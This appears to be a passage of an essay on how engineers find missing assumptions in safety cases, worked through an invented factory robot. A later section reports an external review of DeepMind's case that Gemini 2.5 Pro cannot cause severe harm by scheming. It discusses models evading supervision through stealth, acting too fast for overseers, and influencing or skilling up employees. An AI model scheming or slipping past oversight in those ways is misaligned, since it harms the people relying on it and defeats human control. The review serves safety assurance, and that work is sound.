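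*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses a less strict standard, applying a method called Natural Language Deductivism to AI systems. Deductive steps must be valid, and inductive steps must reach a threshold of probability or credibility set in advance. More arguments can meet this standard, but an inductive step can pass the threshold and still depend on an unstated assumption.

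A theorem prover can detect when a safety case's conclusion doesn't follow from its premises or when the premises contradict each other, but it can't determine whether the premises are true. In one of Rushby's examples, the conclusion that Spiderman is mortal follows validly from the premises that all men are mortal and that Spiderman is a man.

### Contracts between components

A manufacturer who buys components can derive many assumptions from contracts. In engineering, a contract states what a component guarantees and which demands must be met for the guarantee to hold. Two components fit together if the guarantee of one implies the demand of the other. Adler and Klaes propose building safety cases from modules in this way, and any demand that no component can meet passes to the customer, as the clothing assumption did.

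Here is an invented set of contracts for the factory robot:

| Component | Demands | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | The lens is clean, and body heat shows through clothing | It reports every worker within 3 m |
| Controller | It receives a report of every worker within 3 m | It applies the brakes within 0.5 s |
| Brakes | The controller sends a command, and the floor is dry | The robot slows by 2 m/s every second |

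The camera meets the controller's demand, and the controller meets one of the brakes' demands. The three remaining demands, a clean lens, suitable clothing and a dry floor, go on the list of assumptions, and the factory has to ensure that they hold. This bookkeeping keeps track of every demand that a supplier has stated, but it can't reveal one that the supplier overlooked. It also misses the worker's walking speed, which doesn't affect whether any single component meets its contract. The speed matters only when somebody combines the three guarantees into a claim about collisions.

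*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes a chain of contracts for AI agents, in which each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. The middle layer checks the operational design domain, which covers permission as well as physical ability. A robot may be able to get through a crowded hospital corridor at an hour when hospital policy forbids it. If the agent leaves the domain, every later guarantee is invalid. The same would happen if the domain lacked a necessary condition, even if each later contract were correct.

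Contracts can also contain probabilities, which suits components that use machine learning and sometimes make mistakes. *ScenicProver* (2025) presents a framework for verifying systems with such components piece by piece. Its guarantees hold for a specific model of the environment, so somebody still has to justify the model.

### From fault trees to assumptions

Suppliers can derive their demands with a fault tree. An engineer writes an unwanted event at the top and asks what could cause it, then asks the same about each cause. An "or" gate joins causes that are each sufficient, and an "and" gate joins causes that must occur together. In an invented tree for a robot moving slowly, let $H$ be the event that the robot injures a worker, $M$ that the camera misses the worker, $F$ that the contact bumper fails and $B$ that the brakes fail. Suppose that

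$$H = (M \land F) \lor B.$$

The engineer can turn this into a list of assumptions by negating it:

$$\neg H = (\neg M \lor \neg F) \land \neg B.$$

The robot is safe if the brakes work and either the camera or the bumper detects the worker. The engineer can then break $M$ down into a dirty lens, a blocked view and clothing that hides body heat, each of which gives a more specific assumption. If all the assumptions hold, no path through the tree leads to an injury, so the list is complete relative to the tree. But if the engineer never drew a branch for an oven wall as warm as the worker's overalls, negating the tree won't produce an assumption about it.

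Adler and Klaes describe a digital format that records these derivations, the Digital Dependability Identity (DDI). Its core is a formalised safety case linked to the hazard and risk assessment, the system's architecture and fault trees for individual components. An auditor can follow an assumption back to the branch it came from and see how a failure in one component spreads to another. The format can also include a confidence argument about completeness. The format is much better than a bare list because an auditor can look for a missing branch where it should be.

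### What each company knows

The supplier knows how the camera works, the manufacturer knows how the robot uses it, and the operator knows the factory. Adler and Klaes propose that all three work on one safety case that covers the whole chain. An auditor could then check whether the supplier had considered how the manufacturer would install the camera, and whether the manufacturer had considered the conditions in the factory. Trade secrets hinder this, because a supplier may publish only the camera's demands and guarantees.

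Suppose the camera occasionally closes a shutter to recalibrate itself, which freezes the picture for 0.4 seconds. The supplier considers the calibration method secret and leaves the shutter out of the contract. The manufacturer has allowed half a second for the robot to react and, if told about the shutter, would see at once that another 0.4 seconds matters. The operator knows that the cleaners leave the floor wet at six o'clock, when the robot needs more room to stop. No single company knows enough to see that the robot may hit somebody at six o'clock.

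The supplier could solve this without revealing the calibration method by guaranteeing a maximum delay that includes the shutter. But this works only because somebody thought to put delay in the contract. If the camera has a weakness that no contract term covers, the companies will find it only by showing each other more of their work.

### Environment, specification and requirement

*Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (Zave and Jackson, 1997) gives a general account of how a program depends on its environment. It distinguishes the requirement, the specification and domain knowledge. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) explains that a requirement is a condition on the environment, not on the machine. A specification is a restricted kind of requirement that contains everything programmers need to build the machine without knowing more about the environment. Domain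 knowledge describes how the environment behaves whatever the machine does.

If $K$ is the domain knowledge, $S$ the specification and $R$ the requirement, the engineers have to show that

$$K, S \vdash R,$$

which means that $R$ follows logically from $K$ and $S$ together. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach this to students as the Zave–Jackson validation formula.

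For the factory robot, $R$ is that the robot stops before it reaches a worker. $S$ might be that the controller applies the brakes within half a second whenever a warm patch the size of a person appears in the image. Because $R$ is about workers and $S$ is only about warm patches, $K$ has to connect the two with the statement that workers show up as warm patches. Even if a program fulfils $S$ perfectly, the robot can still hit a worker whose jacket keeps them from showing up as a warm patch.

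Engineers can use this to check for missing assumptions. If a term appears in the requirement but not in the specification, some statement in the domain knowledge needs to connect the term to the specification. The check would expose the assumption that workers show up as warm patches, but not the jackets, walls and temperatures for which it is false. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course handout based on Zave and Jackson's paper, defines the environment as the part of the real world relevant to the project. Deciding what is relevant is the difficult part of completing a list of assumptions.

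### Computing the weakest assumption

If a component is small enough to model as a finite set of states, a computer can work out what its environment must do for the component to meet its requirement. *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, 2002) describes an algorithm for this. The algorithm determines whether the component meets its requirement in every environment, in none, or only in some. In the last case, it generates an assumption that is satisfied by exactly those environments in which the component meets its requirement.

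Their small example is a program called the Writer, which shares a variable with its environment. A lock protects the variable, and only one party can hold the lock at a time. The Writer takes the lock, enters its "critical section" to change the variable, leaves the section and releases the lock. The environment can do all these things too, but nothing forces it to take the lock first. The requirement is that the Writer and the environment are never in their critical sections at the same time. The algorithm has three steps:

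1. It combines the Writer, the lock and the requirement into one model, with an error state for any violation. It then hides the Writer's own actions, because the environment can't control them.
2. It works backwards from the error. Suppose the environment has entered its critical section without the lock. The Writer may still be outside, but it can take the lock and enter at any moment, and the environment can't prevent this. The algorithm therefore treats this state as an error as well.
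3. It removes every sequence of environment actions that might end in an error. If the same sequence could end safely or in an error, depending on what the Writer does, the algorithm removes it too.

The remaining assumption is that the environment takes the lock before it enters its critical section and keeps the lock until it leaves. The algorithm doesn't restrict actions that can never happen, such as releasing a lock that the environment doesn't hold.

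Giannakopoulou and colleagues prove that this is the weakest possible assumption. If $M$ is the component, $P$ the requirement and $A$ the generated assumption, then for every environment $E$,

$$E \models A \quad \text{if and only if} \quad E \parallel M \models P.$$

The left side means that the environment satisfies the assumption $A$. The right side means that the environment and the component together satisfy the requirement. So every environment that satisfies $A$ is safe, and every environment that doesn't can lead to a violation. This is stronger than completeness as defined for a list of assumptions, because it also shows that $A$ contains no unnecessary restrictions.

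The researchers tried the algorithm on software for K9, an experimental Mars rover at NASA's Ames Research Center. They first looked at a variable that two parts of the program shared, and they expected to get the usual rule that the environment must hold the lock whenever it uses the variable. To their surprise, the algorithm produced a weaker assumption. While the environment holds the lock, nothing else can change the variable, so the environment will never read a value it did not write. The assumption therefore didn't need to cover what happens after such a read.

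In another test, a developer suspected that the program could break a rule but couldn't produce an example. The rule was that one part of the program must not read a variable after another part had read it but before that other part had cleared it. The algorithm reduced a model with 524 states to an assumption with seven. The assumption was that the other part takes a lock before reading the variable and keeps it until the variable is clear. The design satisfied this assumption, which gave the developers more confidence in the design. However, the researchers translated the design documents into the model by hand, so the result also depends on that translation and on whether the program follows its design.

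In the worst case, the work grows exponentially with the number of states, although this did not happen with the rover. A more important limit is that the assumption can mention only the actions that the component shares with its environment and any other outside actions named in the requirement. The Writer's model has no action for a memory fault that erases the lock, so the algorithm can't generate an assumption about memory faults.

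Newer tools accept approximate answers so that they can handle larger programs. *AutoSOUP* (2026) presents a tool that looks for memory errors in software components. When it finds a possible error, it infers a condition on the component's inputs that would prevent the error, then checks whether the code that calls the component satisfies this condition. If so, it records the condition as an explicit assumption. If not, it reports a genuine error. The conditions may be stricter than necessary, because finding the weakest ones often takes too much computation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using large AI models to translate requirements and counterexamples into candidate safety constraints. This may produce more candidates, but they still need checking against the world.

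### The stopping distance

The same kind of derivation works with physics. In this invented example, the factory robot travels at $v_r = 2$ m/s, takes $t = 0.5$ s to react and brakes at $b = 2$ m/s². It covers $v_r t = 1$ m before it starts to brake and $v_r^2/2b = 1$ m while braking, so it stops in 2.0 m. The camera detects workers at $D = 3$ m, so the robot appears to have a metre to spare.

The calculation describes only the robot's movement, although the claim is about the distance between the robot and a worker. If the worker approaches at speed $v_w$, the distance closes further during the $t + v_r/b = 1.5$ s that the robot takes to stop. The condition for safety is then

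$$v_r t + \frac{v_r^2}{2b} + v_w\left(t + \frac{v_r}{b}\right) \le D.$$

A wet floor that halves the braking changes $b$ to 1 m/s².

| Worker | Floor | Distance needed | Result with a range of 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | Dry | 2.0 m | The robot stops in time |
| Approaches at 1.6 m/s | Dry | 4.4 m | Collision |
| Stands still | Wet | 3.0 m | The robot stops with no margin |
| Approaches at 1.6 m/s | Wet | 7.0 m | Collision |

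The first calculation therefore depended on two unlisted assumptions, that the worker stands still and that the floor is dry. The formula also shows how much each can be relaxed. On a dry floor, the worker can approach at up to about 0.67 m/s, a slow shuffle. If the worker stands still, the brakes need only achieve 1 m/s². Slowing the robot to 1.3 m/s would remove the need for workers to stand still, because on a dry floor it would then stop in time for somebody approaching at 1.6 m/s. If the camera's shutter adds 0.4 s to the reaction time, the stopping distance for a stationary worker rises to 2.8 m on a dry floor and 3.8 m on a wet one.

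But the manufacturer cannot derive from this formula the assumption that clothing does not hide body heat. Clothing affects the detection range $D$, which is fixed at 3 m in the formula. If an insulated jacket reduces the range to zero, the formula correctly predicts a collision, but nothing in it indicates that jackets could have this effect. A careful engineer might usefully ask what each symbol depends on, but to answer that for $D$, the engineer would need to know about infrared cameras and what people wear to work.

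### Causal models of the environment

One remedy is to model more of the environment. Car makers often describe an operational design domain as a classification tree, which divides operating conditions into branches such as weather and road surface and lists the possible values of each. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that complex domains need more general descriptions than trees. A tree for the factory might list dry or wet floors and clear or steamy air on separate branches, but it wouldn't show whether wet floors and steamy air tend to occur together.

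Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, propose describing the circumstances in which a system can operate safely with a model that computers can check. It covers the environment, the context and the system's own condition, and combines fixed constraints, probabilities and causes. It builds on structural causal models, in which each variable $X_i$ is a function of its direct causes and of a term $U_i$ for everything the model leaves out:

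$$X_i = f_i(\text{direct causes of } X_i,\; U_i).$$

To see how including causes in a model helps, suppose that the factory's parts washer sometimes leaks water and steam together (the numbers are again invented). The steam cuts the camera's range from 3 m to 2.5 m, and the water halves the robot's braking. For a worker who stands still, the robot stops in time with only steam (2.0 m needed, 2.5 m available) and barely stops in time with only water (3.0 m needed, 3.0 m available). With both, it needs 3.0 m but has only 2.5 m, so it hits the worker. If each condition occurred 2 percent of the time and they were independent, they would coincide 0.04 percent of the time. Because the washer causes both, they may coincide almost 2 percent of the time, about fifty times as often. A causal model includes the washer and its two effects, so the engineers can see that they need an assumption about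 the combination.

A causal model can also predict the effect of a change. Anti-slip mats by the washer would restore the braking but leave the steam, and the robot would then need 2.0 m of the available 2.5 m to stop. Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that models which only predict are not enough for this purpose. Such a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety case has to establish how worsening visibility affects safety. Zou adds that these models usually don't represent operating assumptions explicitly.

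Zou and colleagues expect their models to help reduce uncertainty, but they still want to monitor systems in use to compensate for the AI's remaining weaknesses. They illustrate the method with hazard analysis for automated driving, which shows how to use it but doesn't measure how many missing assumptions it finds. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, examine the causes of uncertainty in safety arguments for such systems more generally. They conclude only that a combination of new methods "may go some way" towards closing the gap with conventional systems.

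If nobody includes a variable in a causal model, its effects end up in the terms $U_i$. Engineers can sometimes detect the omission. If they had left out the washer, measurements would show water and steam occurring together more often than the model predicted, which would suggest a common cause. But leaving out an oven wall that only makes workers harder to see would produce no such pattern, just some unexplained misses by the camera. Engineers can also build the description from recordings instead of expert opinion, and *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) sets out a mathematical framework for this. However, the description can't include the temperature of the walls if nobody recorded it.

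### From the model to the factory

All these methods prove something about a model, and engineers need further assumptions to apply the result to a real machine. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, express this as a formula. In simplified notation, let $\hat{G}$ be a guarantee about the model, $G$ the corresponding guarantee about the real system in its environment, and $A$ an assumption that relates the two. Then

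$$\hat{G}(\text{model}) \land A(\text{model}, \text{world}) \Rightarrow G(\text{world}).$$

One of their examples of $A$ is that the data a system receives in use follow the same distribution as its training data. A proof about the model can't establish this, because it is partly a statement about the world.

Li and colleagues also studied which assumptions researchers write down. They collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on machines controlled by software, published between 2014 and 2024, and labelled each assumption by subject. Of the labels, 53.8 percent concerned the model itself, such as its structure or accuracy, and only 8.5 percent concerned sensing and perception. Safety was the most common guarantee, but the assumptions behind safety guarantees concerned perception less often than those behind guarantees of feasibility or performance. Li and colleagues infer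 that many papers take accurate sensors for granted. One paper instead proved safety on the explicit condition that no more than a fixed number of measurements go missing in any period.

The percentages measure what researchers stated, so they can't show how many assumptions were missing. Some papers may also have included the limits of perception in a broader assumption about the model. Even so, the survey suggests that the clothing assumption is a typical omission. Researchers who prove that a robot stops in time tend to write down assumptions about its motion, because their equations describe motion.

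Proof therefore gives only relative completeness. If the manufacturer lists every condition that the stopping formula requires, those conditions rule out every collision that the formula can describe. This helps reviewers, who no longer have to search for gaps in the reasoning and can concentrate on whether speed, reaction time, braking and a fixed detection range are the only factors that matter. To learn about the jacket and the oven wall, the manufacturer has to ask people who know the factory or test the robot there.

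## Evidence from expert search and outside challenge

People who know the factory can point out assumptions that no formula contains. But if they are simply asked what might go wrong, they will mostly talk about the last accident and their own specialities. Safety engineers therefore use methods that make a group look at every part of a system in turn. The robot manufacturer can try three of these methods on its list of five assumptions: the camera is in working order, body heat shows through the permitted overalls, the overalls are at least 4 °C warmer or cooler than the background, nothing blocks the view, and the floor is dry. The findings in this example are invented.

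### Guide words

Engineers at the British company ICI developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1960s for chemical plants. A team of people with different jobs combines each design parameter, such as the flow in a pipe, with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "reverse". They discuss what could cause each combination and what would happen next. Given "reverse flow", for example, they look for ways liquid could run back into a tank.

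For the robot, let the parameter be the infrared radiation that travels from the worker to the camera.

| Guide word | What could happen | What the list lacks |
|---|---|---|
| No | The worker stands behind a glass door, which blocks the radiation although people can see through it | A rule that "nothing blocks the view" includes glass |
| More | A glowing casting is in the picture, and the camera lowers its sensitivity | Nothing very hot is in view with the worker |
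| Less | Steam weakens the radiation | An assumption about steam, a gap the manufacturer has already recorded |
| Reverse | The worker is cooler than the wall behind | The software recognises cool figures as well as warm ones |
| As well as | Two workers carry a crate and appear as one wide patch | The software recognises people who are close together |
| Late | The picture reaches the controller after a delay | A limit on the delay |

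The "reverse" row exposes a mistake in an assumption the manufacturer thought was settled. The list allows overalls cooler than the background, but the controller brakes only for warm patches. A worker in front of an oven wall at 45 °C can therefore satisfy all five assumptions and still be hit.

When the team has discussed every guide word for every parameter, it can truthfully claim that it skipped no combination. This completeness is relative to the list of parameters, because the guide words only help people vary what they have already listed. Varying infrared radiation, for example, would not lead the team to consider a wet floor. The results also depend on who attends. Somebody has to know that cameras adjust their sensitivity, and the guide word "late" will bring up the camera's secret calibration shutter only if the supplier's engineer is there and willing to mention it.

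### The control loop

Leveson's systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is based on commands rather than parameters. Analysts draw a diagram of the controllers, both human and automatic, with the commands they issue and the feedback they receive. A command can be dangerous in four ways: the controller may fail to issue it, issue it when it does harm, issue it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or end it too soon or too late. The analysts look for causes of each problem anywhere in the control loop.

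One pass through the robot's brake command produces three new findings. The controller may fail to brake because a shift leader, annoyed by needless stops for crates of warm castings, has switched the detection off. The camera still works in that case, so no listed assumption is false. The controller may also end the brake command too soon, because the software classifies any warm patch that stays still for ten seconds as a machine. If a worker crouches to pick up dropped screws, the robot stops, waits ten seconds and drives on.

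The third finding is that braking can itself do harm, because the robot's load of castings may slide off onto the worker if it stops hard. This hazard doesn't contradict the claim that the robot stops before it reaches the worker, so a complete list of assumptions for that claim could leave it out. The manufacturer needs a broader safety claim as well as a longer list.

STPA covers people and organisations that a HAZOP on infrared radiation would miss, but it starts from a diagram that the analysts draw. If they leave the cleaners out of it, they probably won't discover that the floor is wet at six o'clock.

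### Layers of the environment

Developers of automated vehicles often describe a road scene in six layers: the road, the structures beside it, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving road users, weather and light, and digital information. The manufacturer can adapt these layers to the factory and use them as a checklist while walking through the hall.

The bottom layer, the hall, includes a ramp by the loading bay, where the robot needs more room to stop even if the floor is dry. The moving things include delivery drivers in their own winter coats. The second assumption is that body heat shows through the permitted overalls, but nothing on the list requires everybody in the hall to wear them. In the digital layer, the team learns that the supplier can update the camera's software remotely, so the version in use may differ from the one used in the trials.

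This checklist takes little training to use and covers things that don't fit in a control diagram. But it doesn't help a team work out how the items interact, and its headings are so broad that a tired team can tick off "temporary changes" after thinking of only one.

Each method revealed gaps that the previous ones had missed, which should worry the manufacturer. There would have been more reason for confidence if the third method had revealed only gaps that were already known.

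### Doubts about the argument

The same kind of search works on a safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* suggests applying a fixed set of guide words to each claim, assumption and item of evidence, as one would to the parts of a chemical plant. A team would use this search to look for defeaters.

*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) traces two of the three kinds of defeater to the philosopher John Pollock and the third to later work on safety cases. Suppose the manufacturer claims that the camera reports every worker within 3 metres, and its evidence is a set of staged crossings. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a recording of a worker the camera missed. An undermining defeater challenges the evidence, for example by showing that the testers repeated some failed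 runs and logged only the second attempt. An undercutting defeater challenges the step from the evidence to the claim. If every worker in the trials wore new overalls, the log may be accurate and the claim may be true, but the trials don't show that the camera can detect people in old, oily overalls.

A missing assumption usually appears as an undercutting defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby treat it as a special case because it is easy to repair. The safety case's author adds the assumption, with evidence if necessary, and can leave the rest of the argument unchanged. They quote the philosopher Slavoj Žižek, who describes "silent presuppositions we are not aware of" as a major source of error.

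Their software marks a claim as unsupported, rather than false, when someone raises a defeater against it or against the argument beneath it. Every claim that depends on it also becomes unsupported, up to the top of the case. Marking those higher claims false would be a fallacy. If the camera misses some workers, this argument no longer shows that the robot is safe, but the robot may still be safe because of its bumper.

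Outsiders can help find defeaters before a case is finished. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote template arguments for autonomous systems for the British defence ministry's research laboratory, and took parts of them to two workshops where officials and experts from the United States and Germany looked for defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues' standard sources of doubt include the possibility that the case is incomplete. They also suggest writing a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false.

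### Confidence by elimination

In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed establishing a scientific theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh, turned this idea into a method for safety cases called eliminative argumentation. The safety case's author lists the reasons to doubt a claim, called defeaters, and tries to remove each one with evidence or further argument. Confidence in the claim grows with each defeater removed. An author who has removed three of five defeaters writes this as 3|5, which is a count and not a probability.

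This gives an author credit for looking for problems, which an ordinary safety case doesn't. But the count includes only listed doubts. A team that thinks of one easy doubt and removes it scores 1|1. If a careful team at 5|5 then realizes that steam is another source of doubt, its score drops to 5|6, although the robot is no more dangerous than before and the team knows more about it.

The difficulty is easy to see in logic. Let $U$ mean that the robot is unsafe, and let $D_1, \dots, D_n$ be the listed ways in which it could be unsafe. Refuting all of them shows that the robot is safe only with the further premise

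$$U \Rightarrow D_1 \lor D_2 \lor \dots \lor D_n,$$

which means that any unsafe robot is unsafe in one of the listed ways. This premise is a claim of completeness, so eliminative argumentation faces the same regress objection as other confidence arguments.

It is also unclear whether removing a doubt should make an author more confident than they were before thinking of it, or only as confident. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* leaves this open. The answer probably depends on how confident the author was to begin with. An auditor who had already allowed for unknown problems with the camera can become more confident when one of them turns up and the manufacturer fixes it. An auditor who had assumed there were none should perhaps end up less confident than before, because a team that overlooked steam may have overlooked other things.

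### Arguments that nothing new would overturn

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, has a stricter aim. They want a safety case to be indefeasible, which means that its authors have dealt with every doubt they identified and are confident that "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision". Authors may accept a remaining doubt, such as the possibility that a system designed to survive two faults could meet three, as long as they have examined it and consciously decided to accept it.

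Indefeasibility requires more than good reasons. The robot's manufacturer may have had good reasons to believe the robot was safe when its list had only two assumptions. But anyone who then heard about the oven wall would have changed their mind, so the case was defeasible all along.

By Bloomfield and Rushby's account, a case is not indefeasible if there *may* be doubts that nobody knows about. Taken literally, this rules out every safety case, because there may always be such doubts. They acknowledge this problem for hazards. Engineers can't know that they have identified every hazard in a system, so an argument that covers each hazard in turn shows only that "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe", not that the system is safe in all circumstances. Their method for estimating the combined weight of the remaining doubts likewise assumes that all of them have been identified.

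Indefeasibility works as a goal and as a rule for when to stop, but inspecting the finished argument can't show that a team has achieved it. To judge whether any credible doubts remain, a reviewer has to consider who searched for them, how they searched and whether they wanted to find any.

### Searchers who want to find something

Developers usually want their system to be safe, and this affects what they notice. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares them to defence lawyers, whose bias does little harm as long as a prosecutor works just as hard on the other side. It recommends three rounds of challenge, with the team revising the case after each one. The team first attacks its own case, for example by imagining that the case has failed and working out the most likely reason. Colleagues who didn't work on the case then look for further defeaters, and finally outsiders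 do the same. The paper cites an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. A member of the review team attributed the finding partly to having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

To try this out, the researchers used part of a hypothetical safety case which claims that criminals couldn't use an AI system to cause unacceptable harm through cyberattacks. In one step, the developer argues that it would take no more than seven days to detect a new type of attack and switch the system off, because each of three activities takes only a certain number of days. This also assumes that there is no delay between one activity and the next, which is easy to doubt once it is written down. Another defeater is that a company under commercial pressure may not follow its own emergency procedure, even if the procedure worked in a drill.

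The paper also provides a checklist of 19 kinds of defeater in four groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | Circular arguments, and key terms that change their meaning |
| Uncertainty about the future | Attackers with undisclosed tools, and unexpected uses of the system |
| Doubts about completeness | Dependence on other systems, and safety cases whose assumptions conflict |
| Cognitive biases | Considering only the risks that come easily to mind |

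Some checklist items can lead to specific assumptions. For instance, checking whether two safety cases conflict could reveal that each relies on the other system to detect an intruder. Other items can't, such as "unknown unknowns", which advises only admitting the limits of the evidence and planning to monitor for unforeseen risks. The researchers didn't test whether people find more defeaters with the checklist than without it, and the one reviewer of the infusion pump case found a shorter checklist slower than searching freely.

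Bloomfield and Rushby sort the doubts that remain into three categories: whether the reasoning is deductive, whether the evidence is good enough, and whether valid steps are sound in this setting. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tentatively adds a fourth, contextual doubt, which is about outside conditions that affect safety but that the developer can't control, such as what attackers will be able to do next year. Assumptions about context that are missing from the safety case are a natural source of this doubt.

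Contextual doubt is hard to handle because the usual methods assume that people know what they are doubtful about. Nobody can test an AI system on types of attack that don't exist yet, so the hypothetical developer relies on detecting them when they appear. But detection may fail, and accepting that remaining risk requires estimating the harm from attacks that nobody can describe. The paper suggests relying more on resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, whatever the cause. The robot's bumper is a small example.

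### An outside review of a real case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a search of this kind, applied to Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming. Six people spent about a day a week on it for three months. They had little contact with the developers and set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy.

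Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that they would not influence one another. The team then checked the scope and logic of the case, drew a model of the system, worked out how it could cause severe harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-cases. Two members went through separate branches of the argument step by step and criticised each other's findings.

The developers' central argument is that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: a basic awareness of its own situation, and stealth equal to that of the best humans. They argue that the model lacks at least one of them. The reviewers found that this rests on several assumptions that the case doesn't establish:

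- *The system.* The developers tested the language model, but a working AI agent also has tools, memory, permissions and human supervisors. The reviewers' diagram has eleven components, and the tests cover one of them. The other components could supply what the model lacks, for example if a prompt contains details of the company's network.
- *The oversight.* The developers reason that employees under ordinary supervision can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar supervision would need exceptional stealth. This assumes that supervision has worked well enough on people, that companies will supervise AI at least as closely, and that AI resembles people in the ways that matter.
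- *The period.* The developers expect the case to hold for the model's immediate successors over about four months. Meanwhile they are trying to improve planning and other useful skills that also make stealth easier.

The reviewers challenge the assumption about oversight by citing two accidents that did harm without any stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended orders. But Knight Capital's loss is below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers set for severe financial harm because the developers had not defined one. Most of the developers' paper is also about deliberate scheming rather than accidents. The examples count against the safety case mainly because its top claim is broader than its argument.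 Read literally, the claim is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned, whether by scheming or in any other way.

The review lists 20 defeaters. The developers had already noted half of them, including that a model might act too fast for human supervisors and that a company might supervise it less to save money. Some of the ten new ones are more fundamental, such as the objection that a model with no awareness of its situation could still do harm if someone gave it the relevant information. These additions support using outside reviewers, although we can't tell from a single review how many defeaters both they and the developers missed.

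Taken together, the doubts the reviewers wrote down on first reading included many of the problems that the structured work later developed. When the reviewers compared the two sets at the end, they found a few significant early points that the structured work had not followed up. One was that the case treats scheming as something a model either can or can't do, although the ability may be partial. A team that discards its rough notes once the formal analysis begins may therefore lose assumptions it has already found.

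The developers regard their own ten defeaters as important but expect the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers take this to mean that the developers accept the defeaters as residual doubts. They object that the case neither estimates the risks nor explains why they are acceptable. In a safety-critical case, somebody should assess each remaining doubt, tell the decision-maker about it and get it accepted. The reviewers also suggest that outsiders form their own view of the remaining risk before reading the developer's.

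It isn't clear whether the developers used the case to decide on deployment. If they meant it as research, the reviewers held it to a standard it wasn't meant to meet. The reviewers acknowledge this uncertainty and praise the developers for publishing the argument and listing some of its weaknesses, which gave outsiders much more to examine.

### Recording doubts and who understands them

Teams often describe a doubt in one line that means little to someone reading it years later. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for recording doubts. They derived 16 criteria from 46 papers on safety cases and related kinds of documentation. The form has spaces for what the doubt affects, why it matters, who found it, when and where it applies, how the team is dealing with it, and what assumptions lie behind it.

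In the first example, a drone combines several sensors to detect other aircraft. The safety case assumes that several sensors are more reliable than one. According to the card, this assumption fails when the sensors are badly calibrated, because combining them amplifies their shared errors. The second example concerns a program made of DNA molecules. Filling in the card revealed assumptions about reaction speeds that were implicit in the original argument.

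A card also gives reviewers more to question. The drone card states that evasive manoeuvres came more than 1.5 seconds late and that this broke a two-second limit, but the second claim doesn't follow from the first without further information. Reviewers could not have noticed this gap in a one-line note about sensor problems.

Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", which means choosing or omitting doubts to make a case look robust. For example, a developer could fill in fifty cards about trivial problems and none about the oven wall. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on examples but haven't yet studied how other people use them. The cards improve the record of the doubts a team has found, but having many cards isn't evidence that the team found every doubt.

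A good record is also of little use if the decision-maker doesn't understand it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, published in August 2026, warns that a company in a hurry can now use AI to write a coherent safety case that nobody there understands. The paper proposes that decision-makers write a "personal understanding statement" covering the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision, and why they are facing this decision rather than another. They should be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict the effect of changes, challenge it and say how it might need revising.

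The statement records what the decision-maker doesn't understand and whether the decision depends on it. A factory director doesn't need to know how the camera's sensor works if only its test results matter. But a director who is about to approve a second oven, and doesn't know why the list includes an assumption about background temperature, has to find out why first. The director should also record any vague unease, because it may come from an assumption that nobody has examined.

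A team of four tried the proposal for 12 weeks on a fictional company, RobotCorp, that wants to use an AI coding agent. The most useful step for finding missing assumptions was comparing the safety case with official British guidance on employees who misuse their access. The team realised that its case hadn't considered that the AI might influence employees, teach a malicious employee new skills or obtain data for someone else. The team also wrote tests of the decision-maker's understanding, but nobody has taken them, so it isn't known whether people who pass would notice more gaps.

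### When finding nothing is evidence

Suppose a new team spends a week on the manufacturer's revised list and finds no further gaps. How strongly this suggests that the list is complete depends on how likely the team was to find a gap if there was one. If someone searches a small, well-lit room for an elephant and doesn't see one, there is no elephant, because it would be hard to miss. Concluding that the list is complete merely because nobody has shown that it is incomplete is an argument from ignorance, since the same reasoning would apply if the team had never searched.

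Bloomfield and Rushby recommend weighing evidence by comparing how likely it is if a claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. Call these two probabilities $p$ and $q$. One measure they discuss is

$$\frac{p - q}{p + q},$$

which is zero for worthless evidence and approaches one for very strong evidence. Here the claim is that the list has no serious gap, and the evidence is that the team found none. If there is no gap, the team will certainly find none, assuming that it raises no false alarms, so $p = 1$. If there is one, let $d$ be the chance that the team finds it. Then $q = 1 - d$, and the measure becomes $d/(2-d)$.

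| Chance of finding a gap, $d$ | Weight of finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 |

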